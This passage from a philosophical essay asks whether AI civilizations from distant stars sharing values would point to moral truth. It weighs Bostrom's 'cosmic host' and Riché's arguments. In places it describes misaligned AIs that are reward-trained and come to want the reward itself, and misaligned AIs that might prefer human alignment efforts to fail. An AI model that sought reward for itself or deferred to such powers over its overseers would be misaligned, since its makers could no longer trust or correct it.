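Distance partly solves this problem, because nothing travels faster than light. If two civilizations arose at about the same time around stars 40,000 light years apart, neither could have influenced the other for 40,000 years. Reliable records from that period would show what each line of machines valued before it could have heard of the other. If those values matched closely, a treaty between the two could not be the reason, though an older third civilization might have visited both. If the records showed that their values had differed and then converged soon after first contact, the obvious explanation would be a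 treaty or a conquest. But they might also have persuaded each other with good arguments, so people would want to read what they said to each other.

### Going wrong in the same direction

Bostrom raises the less comfortable possibility that almost every alignment failure that actually happens, in any civilization, produces AIs misaligned in the same direction, even though a misaligned AI could in principle have any of countless goals. He gives no estimate of how likely this is.

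If most civilizations train their machines by rewarding good results, many of the machines might come to want the reward itself. Ten such machines would sound as if they shared a goal, because all of them would say they wanted high reward, but each would want it for itself. Bostrom notes that machines with this goal would gain little from another one arriving, since it would only compete with them for resources.

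A good test of whether two machines share values is whether they care which of them controls resources. If both want the galaxy to contain as many gardens as possible, neither should care much which of them owns a given star, unless it doubts the other's competence. If they guard their stars from each other, their goals are alike only in form, like those of two people who each want to win the same race.

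Agreement due to moral truth can look very similar from outside to agreement due to a shared failure, because in both cases machines from different civilizations would drift away from what their makers wanted and end up with the same values. How the machines were made should help distinguish the two. A truth that any good reasoner can find should turn up in all of them, while a failure caused by reward training should be missing from machines whose makers had written out their goals or copied a living brain.

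| Cause of agreement | Where it should be strongest | Where it should be weak or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Moral truth | Among the machines that have reflected most, however they were built | Among machines that never question their goals |
| Similar makers | Among machines that kept the values of similar species | Among machines that lost their makers' values |
| Selection for expansion | On growth and defence, at the edge of expanding regions | On matters that don't affect growth |
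| Correlated reasoning | In policies, among machines that decide in the same way | In what each would do if it believed itself alone |
| Treaty or conquest | Among neighbours, after first contact | In records from before contact |
| Shared failure | Among machines built by the same method | Among machines built by other methods |

Several of these causes could act together, in which case no single row of the table would describe the result. For example, similar species might build machines by similar methods, and those machines might then meet and make a treaty.

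### Bostrom's cosmic host

If powerful agents did settle on common norms, whatever the cause, humanity might have reason to follow them. Bostrom uses the term "cosmic host" for the entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale of existence. These could be galactic civilizations, superintelligences, the operators of a simulation we live in, or a god. He thinks such a host probably exists, because there are several independent ways it could. For instance, our universe may be infinite or one of many.

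Bostrom argues that the host's norms could matter to us practically, because it might reward or punish us, and morally, because we might owe it some consideration. Similarly, a traveller in a shared sleeping compartment should perhaps leave the window open if everyone else wants it open, even if he is strong enough to close it. And if there are moral truths, minds far more capable than ours in nearly everything else may know more of them. He concludes that we should approach the host with humility and try to make any superintelligence we build a good "cosmic citizen".

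The recommendation depends on a chain of assumptions:

1. Advanced agents are rational in a sense that makes it meaningful to speak of their preferences and bargains.
2. At least some of them can coordinate across vast distances, or without any contact.
3. They have stable preferences about what happens far away from them.
4. Those preferences give us a moral or practical reason to comply.
5. A superintelligence could find out what they are.

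If each of the five steps had a 70% chance of being true given the steps before it, the whole chain would have about a 17% chance of being true. A group of alien machines would be useful evidence about the first three steps. It would be weaker evidence about the fourth, since no observation could show by itself that we *ought* to do what powerful strangers prefer. The machines might make the fifth unnecessary by telling us their norms.

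Norms that very different minds could all accept might include keeping beliefs accurate, cooperating with others where both sides gain, avoiding irreversible steps, giving some weight to the interests of every being that has any, and putting the prevention of extreme suffering first. The first three would help an agent with almost any goal, so finding them everywhere would be a case of instrumental convergence. But a machine that cares only about sand has no reason to follow the last two unless it hopes to get something in return. If unrelated machines followed those two even when nobody could repay them, the case for shared values would be much stronger.

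A machine's approval would not mean that our own AI was good for us. Bostrom suggests that the host may care less about a new AI's goals than about whether it cooperates and how easily it is satisfied. He thinks humans are fairly easy to satisfy because we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. But if most members of the host were misaligned AIs with a common goal, they might prefer our alignment efforts to fail too, because that would produce another AI that shared their goal.

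### Questions worth asking the machines

*Terrestrial and extraterrestrial altruism* proposes asking aliens whether one should tell the truth, keep promises and be just, instead of asking them about the value of pi. Agreement on these questions would be poor evidence of shared values, because any agents that deal with each other repeatedly will do better if they can rely on each other's word, whatever their ultimate goals.

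A story by the philosopher Joel Kupperman, retold by Asla, shows how little such rules can guarantee. Aliens called the Throgs conquer Earth with better technology, though they are no more intelligent than we are. After a period of peace, they discover that they enjoy skinning randomly chosen humans alive. Humanity sends its best philosophers to explain that this is wrong. The Throgs listen to every argument and remain unconvinced. They would agree with us about keeping promises, but they recognize only duties that come from agreements between equals or from the conditions of Throg life.

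The machines' moral beliefs and their final values would also need separate tests since, as Asla notes, even people can knowingly do evil.

As with a single machine, choices that use up resources and bring no advantage would be stronger evidence of shared values than choices that benefit the machine. If 95% of machines would keep treaties when values converge and 90% would when they don't, finding that all of ten independent lineages kept theirs would multiply the odds on convergence by only 1.7. A lineage might instead be found to have spent a tenth of its energy, in secret, on sheltering microbes it had already studied completely. If 60% of machines would do that under convergence and 5% otherwise, finding that three out of three independent lineages had done it would multiply the odds by 1,728.

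Agreement on detailed answers would also be useful evidence, because such answers can differ in so many ways. Nearly everyone might say that the suffering of simple animals matters less than that of complex ones. But if two unrelated machines also gave the same number, to three digits, for how much a worm's pain matters relative to a dog's, the match would be unlikely to be chance. Researchers would still need to check whether both machines had simply adopted an obvious number for convenience, such as the ratio of the animals' nerve cells.

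### What disagreement would show

Disagreement would be easier to interpret than agreement, which has at least six possible causes. If machines that were intelligent, well informed and free from threats still wanted different things after long reflection, it would be hard to maintain that intelligence leads every mind to the same values. These conditions matter because a machine under threat may be following orders, one with poor information may not have finished thinking, and one whose makers locked its goals may never have reflected on them.

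Two lineages that meet all of these conditions might have a 5% chance of disagreeing about fundamentals if convergence is true, and perhaps an 80% chance if it is false. One clear disagreement would then reduce the probability of convergence from 50% to about 6%. A defender of convergence could always reply that the machines were not yet wise enough. To keep the claim testable, people would have to specify beforehand how much reflection is enough, without judging a machine's wisdom by its values.

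If reflection leads minds to one of a small number of stable goals, comparing several lineages could also help estimate that number. If there were twelve equally likely stable goals, ten independent machines would have only a 0.4% chance of all having different ones, compared with 63% if there were a hundred. Finding ten different goals would therefore make a short list very unlikely. If the machines' goals fell into three tight groups, a short list would look plausible, unless the groups simply matched which machines had been in contact.

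Disagreement among the machines about values would count against the hope that making a machine intelligent enough will also make it good. It would not disprove moral truth, and neither would a single machine whose goal was to count sand.

### Shared values need not be good ones

Even if the machines agreed completely, we would not know how good a future they would make by our standards. Some alien civilizations and their machines might build societies that humans would find strange and wonderful. Others might fill their region of space with copies of something worthless, or might be brilliant without having any experiences. Having more in common with us would not always make them better, because a species that can suffer and bear grudges as we do is capable of cruelties that a machine interested only in a material such as sand would never consider.

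Riché collects earlier arguments on both sides. Humans seem unusually compassionate among Earth's animals, which suggests that a random alien species might care less about others. But humans tend to overrate themselves, and our descendants might cause more suffering than beings without feelings would. Selection for expansion is another reason for doubt, because agents who worry about causing suffering will hesitate more to expand than those who don't.

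The cause of the agreement would also determine how seriously we should take it as moral advice. If ten lineages had each reached the same answer by reasoning independently, their agreement should carry weight, as it would if ten mathematicians had independently proved the same theorem. If they agreed because the fastest colonizers had displaced everyone else, their agreement would not be a moral argument for their values.

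The answer could change the priorities of people who want the far future to go well, whoever shapes it. Riché argues that if other civilizations will claim most of the resources anyway and use them about as well as we would, then preventing human extinction matters less than it seems, and ensuring that whatever leaves Earth is aligned matters more. He proposes, among other things, giving early AI systems a removable preference against colonizing space, so that a misaligned system would be less likely to spread. Finding neighbours whose values we admired would strengthen his case. If the neighbours all agreed with one another but cared about nothing that we value, other civilizations would no longer be an acceptable substitute for humanity, and preventing our extinction would matter as much as before.
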